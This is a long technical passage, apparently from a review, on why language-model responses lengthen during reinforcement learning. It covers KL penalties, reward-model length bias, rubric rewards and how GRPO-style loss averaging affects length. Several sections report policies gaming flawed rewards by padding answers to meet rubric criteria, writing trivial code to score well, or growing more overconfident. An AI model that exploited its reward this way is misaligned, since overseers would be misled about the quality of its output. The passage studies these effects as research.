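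The limit comes from the KL penalty for never stopping. A policy that never emits the end token diverges from the reference by log(1/0.99), or 0.01005 nats, at each token. If the per-token bonus exceeds the penalty for that divergence, every further token brings a net gain, and the objective has no maximum.

In practice, a token limit ends the growth. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the average length would be about 2,000 at a ratio of 0.01 and about 3,700 at 0.012, where the limit mostly determines the length.

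The abrupt failure also depends on the reference model's length distribution. If its lengths followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, a ratio of 0.005 would add 4.5 tokens, a ratio of 0.01 would add nine, and there would be no threshold. Real models probably fall between the two cases, because they usually stop after a finished answer but occasionally get stuck in a repeating loop. If the reference model has a 0.01% chance of stopping at each token in such a loop, the theoretical threshold drops to about 0.0001, however rarely the loop occurs. But a loop that occurs once in a million responses may never appear in training.

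The way developers apply the penalty also matters. Early preference training subtracted it from the reward, whereas training on reasoning tasks often adds it directly to the loss at each token of the sampled responses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, say developers do this to avoid penalising response length. The gradient then doesn't account for a longer response incurring the penalty at more tokens. In the stopping example, if the loss sums over tokens, this omission lowers the threshold from 0.01005 to about 0.0037, where responses average only about 270 tokens.

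A bounded reward doesn't produce this kind of runaway. Rad and colleagues modelled training with an unreliable verifier. Without a KL penalty, a verifier worse than chance eventually made every answer wrong. Adding the penalty with any positive weight β prevented this total collapse and gave a stable mixture of right and wrong answers, although with a very small β almost all the answers could be wrong.

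### Filler that the reference model finds likely

If the reference model adds a 200-token summary to half of its answers, a policy that always adds one, worded as the reference would word it, has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference. The divergence would be the same for a 2,000-token summary, because the policy differs from the reference only in how often it adds one. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, the penalty is 0.0007 of the reward for a correct answer.

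By comparison, a useful method that appears in one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses adds 9.2 nats to the KL divergence when fully adopted, about 13 times as much as the summary. The KL penalty penalises text that the reference model rarely produces, so it discourages strange padding, such as thousands of repetitions of one word, but does little against padding that pretraining made common.

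Huang and colleagues describe the same weakness more generally. The usual penalty, reverse KL, increases when the policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference model, but increases little when the policy drops things the reference would have written. A policy can therefore settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference already used them.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on AIME 2024 was about to decline, then continued training with the best checkpoint as the reference. Setting β to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1 the model was stable but stopped improving. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL, which measures how much of the reference's behaviour the policy has lost, fell much more slowly. The experiment concerned accuracy, so it supports the point about shortcuts but only indirectly supports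 the one about padding.

The formula for the optimum suggests why the useful range of β is so narrow. At β = 1, a correct answer's odds rise less than threefold, but at β = 0.1 they rise about 22,000-fold. These factors are rough because GRPO also rescales the scores. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) similarly proves that the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the reward gap between that strategy and the next best, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. If a wordy strategy is slightly more accurate, a weak KL penalty won't preserve the shorter alternative.

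### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In the stopping example, the reward can grow without limit, but very high rewards become exponentially rare under the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a worse case, in which the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that high rewards become rare more slowly than any exponential. Z is then infinite for every β, so the KL-penalised objective has no optimum, however strong the penalty.

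Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. It does this by making extreme errors more common, though still rare. Suppose the reference model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that gets them once in a thousand responses raises the average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. A policy that gets rewards above a million once in a million responses raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. The other responses hardly change, so their quality doesn't improve.

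If the errors have light tails, a policy close to the reference can gain only a little reward. If they are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but a policy that used the best one in 1% of its responses would gain less than 0.03 in average reward while moving about 13 nats from the reference.

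Heavy tails are therefore a poor explanation of verbosity in models like these. The assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of quality is more doubtful. If a reward model overrates long answers, its errors depend on length, which may also be related to quality, and the reassuring theorem no longer applies. Rewards of 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, though the verifier that assigns them can still be wrong.

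### KL strength and length in preference training

Experiments with reward models have had mixed results. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models on three preference datasets with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. They then repeated the training with a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04. The table gives the average response length in tokens.

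| Data | Before training | Standard penalty | Tripled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 | 94 | 97 |

The stronger penalty removed most of the growth on WebGPT and none of it on RLCD. Responses on Stack were already close to the length limit, so they had little room to change. On RLCD, the average reward fell from 5.5 to 5.2 although the responses were no shorter, so the penalty must have limited something other than length. AI judges preferred the models with the stronger penalty in only 43% to 45% of comparisons with the standard models. Even larger coefficients prevented training from converging.

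Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target. With a KL penalty, responses averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT and 98 on RLCD. Without one, they averaged 167 and 163. Judges preferred the penalised models' responses to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. The unpenalised models' responses were longer but were preferred to the original model's less often, at 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to reach the target with more descriptive writing. A KL penalty may therefore improve the extra text as well as limit its amount.

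Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its β plays the same role as in the formula above. They tried β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer responses, as expected. But across their models the KL divergence was only weakly related to length. When they added a separate length penalty at β = 0.05, responses were about as short as at β = 0.5 without one, even though the policy had moved further from the reference. These responses also won more comparisons, by almost 20% on dialogue and almost 15% on summaries. The strong KL penalty had apparently suppressed useful changes along with the extra length.

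A KL penalty can also work against shortening. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes how responses often shrink to almost nothing when models learn from rewards based on their own certainty. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 slowed the shrinkage but didn't stop it. In one run where responses had grown to the maximum length without the penalty, adding it prevented the growth, but the responses collapsed to very short ones.

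### Weak, missing and moving anchors

Many developers who train on verifiable rewards leave out the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that it is usually meant to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A rule that checks the final answer remains accurate however much the text changes, so they set β to zero. This also saves the memory and computation the reference model would need. *SAGE* (2026) lists other groups that have dropped the penalty, weakened it over time or replaced it with forward KL. In *iGRPO*'s (2026) experiments, a few small values of β made little difference to scores, and the final version used zero.

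The argument about accurate verifiers concerns only correctness. Removing the penalty also removes a restraint on style and length, though a weak one.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used the penalty for a different purpose, to stabilise training of a trillion-parameter model directly from its base model. They set β = 0.0001 in the first stage and tested the penalty's effect on a smaller version with 104 billion parameters. Their system generates responses with one program and computes updates with another, and rounding differences make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Without the penalty, this gap grew without limit, the outputs lost their variety and the reward crashed. With it, the gap, the variety of outputs and the reward all remained stable.

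The penalty didn't stop the responses from getting longer, which is unsurprising at this β. Even a bonus of a millionth of a point per token would bring the ratio in the stopping example to 0.01. The tiny coefficient seems to have mattered because it countered small numerical errors before they could build up. The training method was also unusually prone to instability because it was designed to strengthen rare tokens.

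In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from responses written by outdated versions of its policy. A KL penalty of 0.001 in the reward did not prevent training from collapsing, and it lowered the best accuracy. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that only β = 1 made GRPO more stable, and that this also lowered accuracy. The Ring-Zero result therefore may not apply to other training systems.

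Tang and colleagues removed the penalty in the second stage, and training remained stable. But they had already retrained the base model on shortened versions of its own best solutions, which reduced the numerical gap, and had changed the loss calculation for long responses. The stability of the second stage therefore doesn't show that the penalty was unnecessary in the first stage.

Even in the first stage, Tang and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek also updated its reference periodically. Updating the reference limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it can eventually change. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, every round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so five rounds would have the same effect as one round with a fifth of the β. In the stopping example, a bonus/β of 0.002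 against a fixed reference raises the mean length from 100 to 125 tokens, where it stays. If the reference is replaced after each round, the mean rises to 125, 166, 247, 488 and about 19,900 tokens over the first five rounds, and the sixth round has no finite optimum.

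## Reward models that favour length before training starts

Many reward models give longer answers higher scores, much like the small per-token bonus in the stopping example. When a policy learns to write more under such a reward, the growth isn't bloat, because the extra length raises the reward. The optimiser has succeeded on a flawed measure, so the obvious remedy is to fix the measure rather than the search.

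The covariance between length and score helps to separate the two kinds of growth. If a response's score is its true quality plus an error, then

Cov(length, score) = Cov(length, quality) + Cov(length, error)

The last term is zero if the verifier is perfectly accurate. A reward model that overrates long answers makes it positive, so responses can lengthen even when the extra text doesn't improve their quality. If responses grow although both terms are zero, the reward can't explain the growth, and a cause more like those of code bloat becomes plausible.

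Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They attribute longer outputs in preference training to bias in the reward model, and longer outputs under verifiers to inefficient reasoning, where a lot of extra text slightly raises the chance of a correct answer. Removing bias from the reward model helps only in preference training, because a verifier has no learned preference to remove.

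### How much of the reward gain is length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's improvement in reward came from length alone. They grouped responses from before and after reinforcement learning by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the average rewards within each bin. Improvements unrelated to length should raise the reward within bins as well as overall.

| Data | Total gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length |
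|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. The answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped, which makes the comparison less reliable. But when a stronger KL penalty brought the lengths closer together, the gain at equal length was still only 15% of the total. On Stack, the length limit left the policy less to gain by writing more.

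In the earlier experiment, AI judges preferred the model trained with a reward based only on length to the original model about as often as they preferred one trained with the real reward model to the original. The rates differed by at most two percentage points on each dataset, so the learned reward had added almost nothing that these judges could detect.

Length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight responses from the original model, these were longer on average than the length-trained model's responses but won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, against 56% and 64% for the length-trained model. Training for length must have changed what the model wrote as well as how much.

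### Where the bias comes from

The bias begins in the preference data. Always guessing that people preferred the longer answer would be right for 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, where human raters made the choices, and 59.6% in Stack, which uses upvotes on a technical question site. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* suggests that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness.

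Human judgement can't be the only source of the preference for length, because the figure is highest, at 63.1%, for RLCD, which used no human raters. RLCD generates the preferred and rejected replies automatically with different prompts, for example by asking for an unhelpful reply, which may well lead the model to write less. AI judges don't solve the problem either, since Kadam cites evidence that length distorts their verdicts too. Singhal and colleagues gave less weight to their own AI judges for this reason.

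These imbalances are modest, but the reward models learned a strong preference for length from them. Among eight responses to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, even though the reward model picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs. Correlation measures how consistently reward rises with length, not how steeply, so it can be high because the reward model has learned little else.

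Singhal and colleagues found signs that reward models favour length when they tracked a reward model's confidence in each training pair over several passes through the data. Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs. The pairs the model confidently ranked correctly were mostly ones where people had preferred the longer answer, and those it confidently ranked incorrectly were mostly ones where people had preferred the shorter answer. Length is an easy cue to learn because it works the same way for every subject, while checking a fact requires knowledge of that particular fact.

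They then tried to correct the measure by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this change to the data was enough to reverse the growth in length. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the policy trained with the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 with the original reward model. Judges preferred its responses to those of the standard policy 57% of the time.

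Balancing worked less well on the other datasets. On RLCD, it lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation, but the reward model then predicted people's preferences with only 52.6% accuracy, hardly better than guessing.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies a reward. By the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, a policy π is optimal for the reward β × log(π(y) / ref(y)), plus any constant for each prompt. DPO puts this expression into a standard model of preferences, in which the odds that one answer is preferred to another depend on the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels in that difference, leaving a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model. Training adjusts the policy to fit the choices in the data, so if people chose longer answers more often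 than quality alone would justify, making long answers more probable improves the fit.

A small bias in the data can become a large one in the policy. Suppose that two answers are equally good, that the reference model writes each of them half the time, and that raters choose the longer one in 60% of comparisons, about the rate in Stack. The policy that fits these choices has odds of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) in favour of the longer answer:

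| β | How often the policy writes the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% |

Training a reward model on the same choices and then optimising fully against it would give the same result, since both methods have the same optimum. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum. Still, the calculation agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that smaller values of β gave longer responses, and it explains why the length bias remains without a reward model.

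### Newer reward models

Developers have since selected preference data to discourage verbosity, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each problem they prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477).

The oldest reward model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one no more often than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually chose it when it was padded. By contrast, padding a correct answer made several newer models more likely to choose the incorrect one.

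A reward model can penalise padding in mathematics and still favour length elsewhere. Skywork's Llama-based model is one of the newer models that overcorrected, but its scores still rose with length on RewardBench2, a broad collection of prompts and responses. The rank correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the oldest model. Some of this may be justified, because the longer responses in the collection may be better.

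Fein and colleagues also tried repairing the reward models after training by removing the direction in each model's internal vectors that separates padded answers from unpadded ones. On open-ended prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. When they used the models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

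Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used the Skywork model to train a small Llama model with GRPO. Adding a length penalty shortened its responses, but the Llama model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at their original levels.

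Ordinary tests of reward models can miss this because they use a fixed set of responses, while a trained policy writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. Repairing the measure is the right aim, but it requires more than reducing one correlation to zero.

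### The same base model with verifiers and with a reward model

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with verifiers in some runs and Skywork's Llama-based reward model in others. All the runs used PPO with 5,000 prompts and no KL penalty, and gave every token in a batch equal weight, so differences in the KL penalty or the loss can't explain the results.

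On MATH500, the median response length hardly depended on the reward. It was 466 tokens for the base model and between 433 and 557 for all the trained ones. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended instructions, the base model's median was 668 tokens, and the trained models differed much more:

| Training prompts | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 434–440 | 400 |
| Questions from many subjects | 434–440 | 528 |
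| Half mathematics, half chat | – | 665 |
| Chat | – | 729 |

The most striking difference, between responses of about 440 tokens with verifiers and 729 with the reward model, reflects the prompts as well as the reward. Chat prompts have no reference answer, so a verifier can't score them. With the same prompts, the reward model led to longer responses than the verifier after training on many subjects but shorter ones after training on mathematics. The mathematics result fits the findings of Fein and colleagues, in which this reward model is one of those that penalise padding. A reward model's length bias therefore has to be measured on the kind of prompt the policy will train on.

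The base model is also an awkward baseline. On Arena-Hard, another open-ended test, a quarter of its responses reached the 4,096-token limit, which raised its mean length to 1,444 tokens, although the median was only 613. Training eliminated most of these overlong responses. After training with verifiers, the mean fell to between 819 and 861 tokens, while the median rose to between 734 and 740. After training on chat prompts with the reward model, the mean was 1,062 and the median 970.

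Whether verifier training shortened open-ended responses therefore depends on the test and on which average is used. The more robust result is that the chat-trained model wrote more than the verifier-trained models on both tests.

### Rubrics and AI judges

For open-ended tasks, some developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. One criterion in a medical rubric might be that the response names a drug's main side effect. An AI judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met.

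A rubric-based reward can favour longer responses even if the judge has no preference for length. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a response meets six of them, for a reward of 0.6. Adding three paragraphs, each with a 30% chance of meeting one more criterion, raises the expected reward to 0.69. Nothing offsets this gain unless the rubric penalises irrelevant or excessive text.

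*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics with only positive weights. After training with a strong AI judge, the model improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present. Those criteria tended to go with longer responses that made more claims. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges that compared the responses without it preferred the original model. The trained model's responses had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

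A better judge solved only part of the problem, because even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-4o-mini judged responses to medical prompts, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

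*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) concludes that length is "the vehicle, not the cause" of the decline under rubric rewards. A variant with responses 42% shorter scored no better on the study's measure of appropriateness. The data didn't cause the decline either, because fine-tuning directly on the same dataset's responses raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3. The decline appeared when the reward added up separate criteria. Grouping the criteria into a structured protocol worked better. With equal limits of 2,048 tokens, the resulting model won 83% of the decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

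In the audio experiments described earlier, responses shrank to almost nothing under ordinary GRPO but grew out of control under rubrics without a length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* attributes the growth to longer reasoning's ability to meet more criteria. With a fixed rubric, the policy would eventually have no criteria left to meet, but this method kept replacing those that no longer separated good responses from bad ones, so the policy could always gain more reward by writing more.

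Automated scores can also favour very short output. Kadam's review mentions policies that learned to produce trivial code when rewarded on an automated measure of code quality, perhaps because a program that does almost nothing contains few faults to find. As with the responses that shrank under rewards for a model's own certainty, optimising the reward made output shorter rather than longer.

A judge's rate of agreement with better judges is a poor guide to such effects. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on rubric rewards from various AI judges. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with the reference judges on difficult medical questions (an F1 score of about 0.76 for both). Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model finished below its starting score when it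 judged its own responses. Agreement measures how often a judge is wrong, but a policy can exploit only mistakes that depend on something it can change, such as length.

### Useful detail and fitted noise

Some of the length that a reward model favours is useful, because readers often want more detail. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the model trained on chat prompts won 79.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 64.2% for the model trained with a verifier on mathematics. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the figures were 77.0% and 62.8%, so the longer responses were evidently better in other ways too, at least according to an AI judge. On Stack, the longest of the original model's eight responses won 57% of comparisons, so more detail may be particularly useful in technical answers.

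A reward model can also correctly favour longer answers up to a point but keep favouring them beyond it. Suppose an answer's quality peaks at 300 words and falls by ((length − 300)/100)² points at other lengths, while the reward model adds an undeserved 0.02 points per word. Reward then peaks at 400 words. As a policy lengthens its answers from 150 words to 400, their quality improves until 300 words and then declines, but their reward rises throughout. The covariance between length and quality is positive until the answers reach about 300 words, and beyond that only the reward model's error keeps them growing.

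A developer can't tell from the average increase in length how much to remove. Balancing the data so that length never predicts preference would remove the useful part of the relationship between them along with the error.

In genetic programming, too, a flawed measure can reward growth. Suppose each of the 21 target values in the toy run, which come from the curve x² + x + 1, is wrong by 0.1, up or down at random. The correct program, with seven nodes, now has a total error of 2.1. An 81-node program can encode a polynomial with 21 terms that passes through every faulty value exactly, so the larger program gets the better fitness score.

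The larger program is much worse on new inputs. At x = 0.95, between two of the test points, the correct value is about 2.85, and the polynomial typically misses it by about 250. A real run is unlikely to find this exact polynomial, but it could get closer to it by adding terms that each fit a little of the noise.

This growth improves fitness, so it isn't bloat under the Field Guide's definition. It is overfitting, and it is more like the effect of a biased reward model than the spread of inactive code. More fitness cases, or more accurate ones, would reduce the fitness gained from growth, just as better preference data can reduce the reward a language model gains from length. Genetic programming can produce both growth that raises the score and growth that doesn't, even within one run, so this difference doesn't cleanly separate evolved programs from language models.

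Deleting the extra material and scoring the result again can distinguish inactive code from code that fits noise. Removing inactive code leaves a program's fitness unchanged, while removing a term that fits noise makes the program worse on the original fitness cases and usually better on new ones. A developer could similarly delete the closing summaries from a set of responses and score both versions with the reward model. If the scores fall but readers don't miss the summaries, the reward model was favouring text that readers didn't need. If the scores stay the same, the cause of the summaries lies elsewhere in the training.

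## Length preferences hidden in the loss function

An update can favour one response length over another even when the verifier is perfectly accurate. GRPO combines the tokens of a group of responses into a single loss, and the averaging method determines how much each token counts. Because the averaging happens after scoring, a length-neutral reward can't prevent it from introducing a length bias.

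### The division by response length

For one prompt with N responses, GRPO maximises

objective = (1/N) × Σ over responses [(1/L) × Σ over tokens min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)]

Here L is the response's length and A is its advantage. The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its old one, and clip(ρ) is ρ limited to the clipping margin. The factor 1/L makes this a sample-level loss, which gives every response the same total weight. A token in a 1,000-token response therefore counts a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token response.

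Liu and colleagues argued in March 2025 that this division biases the policy toward short correct responses and long incorrect ones. Shorter correct responses get a stronger push per token, and longer incorrect responses get a weaker push away per token.

A policy with the same chance of stopping at every token shows the first preference clearly. Suppose it trains only on correct responses, half of them 300 tokens long and half 700. If all tokens count equally, its average length settles at 500 tokens. With the sample-level loss, it settles at 420, because that loss gives more weight to the end tokens of the short responses. Training the policy only to avoid such responses would push it towards longer ones. In line with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on both correct and incorrect responses wrote more than one fine-tuned on correct responses alone.

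When correct and incorrect responses have the same mix of lengths, the two preferences cancel. The net effect therefore depends on how correct and incorrect responses differ in length.

### Dr. GRPO and the older code

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides each response's summed token loss by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by the response's length. It also no longer divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

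The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. At first, responses lengthened under both algorithms as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A comparison on a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result.

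Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Dividing by the standard deviation scales all advantages in a group equally, so it can't favour one length over another within a group. It could still affect average length by changing how much each question counts.

The same flaw appeared in code before GRPO. PPO's published objective sums over tokens without dividing by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues checked (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) did divide by it. They suspect the mistake came from pretraining code, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed size, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

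This weakens some of the evidence that longer responses are a natural result of learning to reason. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both reproduced DeepSeek's lengthening with PPO, a different algorithm from GRPO, but their code shared GRPO's division by length.

The division doesn't always lengthen outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model whose output gets longer with each object it finds in an image. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so the division pushed the model towards finding fewer objects.

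### Counting tokens and measuring the effect on stopping

The most common alternative is a token-level loss, which averages the per-token losses over all tokens. The earlier example of eight responses shows how the two losses differ.

With the token-level loss, the net push toward longer output is the length mass divided by the total number of tokens, or 800/4,000 = 0.2 per token. With the sample-level loss, a response contributes A(L − 1)/L from its ordinary tokens and −A/L from its end token, for a total of A − 2A/L. The A terms cancel across the group, and the remaining −2A/L terms average only about 0.001.

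These figures, like the length mass, only count pushed tokens and don't measure the change in expected length, so we can't conclude from them that the token-level loss lengthens responses 200 times as strongly. If a policy stops after 500 tokens on average, the end token has a probability of about 0.2% at a typical position. Making an ordinary token more probable there barely lowers the end token's probability, while a push on the end token itself affects expected length far more.

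For the policy with a constant stopping probability q, one response changes the end token's logit in exact proportion to A(1 − qL) under the token-level loss and A(1/L − q) under the sample-level loss. The table gives the average change for three groups, before multiplying by the learning rate, with q set to match each group's average length. A negative number means the policy becomes less likely to stop, so its responses get longer.

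| Correct lengths | Incorrect lengths | Token-level | Sample-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500, 700, 700 | 300, 300, 500, 500 | −0.00040 | −0.00048 |
| 600, 600 | 300, 1,700 | +0.00031 | −0.00015 |
| 300, 1,700 | 600, 600 | −0.00031 | +0.00015 |

In the original example, the two losses lengthen responses by about the same amount, despite the 200-fold difference in the count. In the second group, the incorrect responses are longer on average, so the token-level loss shortens the output. The sample-level loss lengthens it, because it barely penalises the 1,700-token incorrect response but strongly discourages stopping after 300 tokens. Both effects are reversed in the third group.

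These groups may explain why developers blame opposite ways of averaging the loss for the same problem. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that the token-level loss favours length whether or not the answer is right. In training Ring-Zero, Tang and colleagues also found that responses grew under a token-level loss and stayed flat under a sample-level one. That would be expected if some correct solutions were very long, as in the third group. A small model that sometimes writes at length without reaching an answer would be closer to the second group, which fits Liu and colleagues' result. Neither source gives the lengths needed to check this.

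The count means little by itself, as another method shows. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) centres the advantages over all tokens instead of over responses, so that the positive and negative pushes on tokens cancel exactly. In the eight-response example, this reduces the count from 0.2 to practically zero. But the end token's logit in the constant-stopping policy still changes by about −0.0004, as before, because subtracting a different baseline from every score doesn't change how well longer responses did relative to shorter ones.

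*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses covariance with the reward to predict changes in several output features, including length. A length prediction still has to account for any length weighting in the loss.

### The imbalance in token-level averaging

The token-level loss became popular because a sample-level loss gives each token in a long response little influence. According to *Part I* (2025), a study of common training techniques, supporters of the token-level loss argued that this made it harder for models to learn from long, complex answers.

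Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, found that the token-level loss has its own problem, which they call sign-length coupling. When correct and incorrect responses differ in length, the longer kind dominates the update. In the eight-response example, 60% of the weight goes to encouraging correct responses and 40% to discouraging incorrect ones. The sample-level loss gives each side 50%.

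In the training runs, incorrect responses were consistently longer than correct ones, so the token-level loss put too much weight on discouraging them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token-level loss drifted well above zero, while the sample-level loss stayed close to zero.

Their alternative method averages the loss over tokens separately for correct and incorrect responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each group. Longer responses still have more influence within their group, but neither group gains weight because its responses are longer. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics and coding tests, at its peak and at the end of training.

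| Model and training data | Sample-level | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the token-level loss suits the first model, whose response lengths vary more, and the sample-level loss suits the second, whose correct and incorrect responses differ more in length. The results fit this only roughly. On DAPO-17k, for example, the first model finished with higher accuracy under the sample-level loss. The balanced version had the highest final accuracy in three of the four cases, but led by only about 0.3 points in two of them.

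*EviRover* (2026) points out that under the token-level loss, a few very long responses can also dominate an update, which is a particular risk for AI agents that take many steps. If seven responses have 500 tokens each and an eighth has 8,000, the eighth carries about 70% of the weight.

### GSPO and its repair

Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, is a variant of GRPO that replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

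ratio = (new probability of the response / old probability)^(1/L)

The exponent brings the division by length back into the gradient. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, from February 2026, argues that GSPO's clipping makes the resulting bias stronger than in GRPO. Clipping in GSPO drops a whole response from the gradient. Developers usually allow the ratio to rise further than it can fall, so clipping removes more incorrect responses than correct ones, which leaves less to offset the preference for short correct responses.

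The paper tested the difference by training a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with each loss and keeping everything else the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made responses grow longer even under GSPO.

The proposed repair, called LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. On validation questions, responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 2,611 tokens with GSPO and 3,940 with LUSPO. Those from the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 6,757 and 11,014. Accuracy also rose, from 37.3% to 41.3% on average across four mathematics tests for the smaller model, and from 59.2% to 76.3% on AIME 2025 for the larger one.

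The reward in these experiments penalized overlong responses, so it was not completely length-neutral. For the two text models, the penalty began only at 28,672 tokens, far above either model's average, so it probably had little effect on the comparison. The gains in accuracy suggest that GSPO had suppressed useful reasoning, but not that all of the extra 4,257 tokens in the larger model's responses were necessary.

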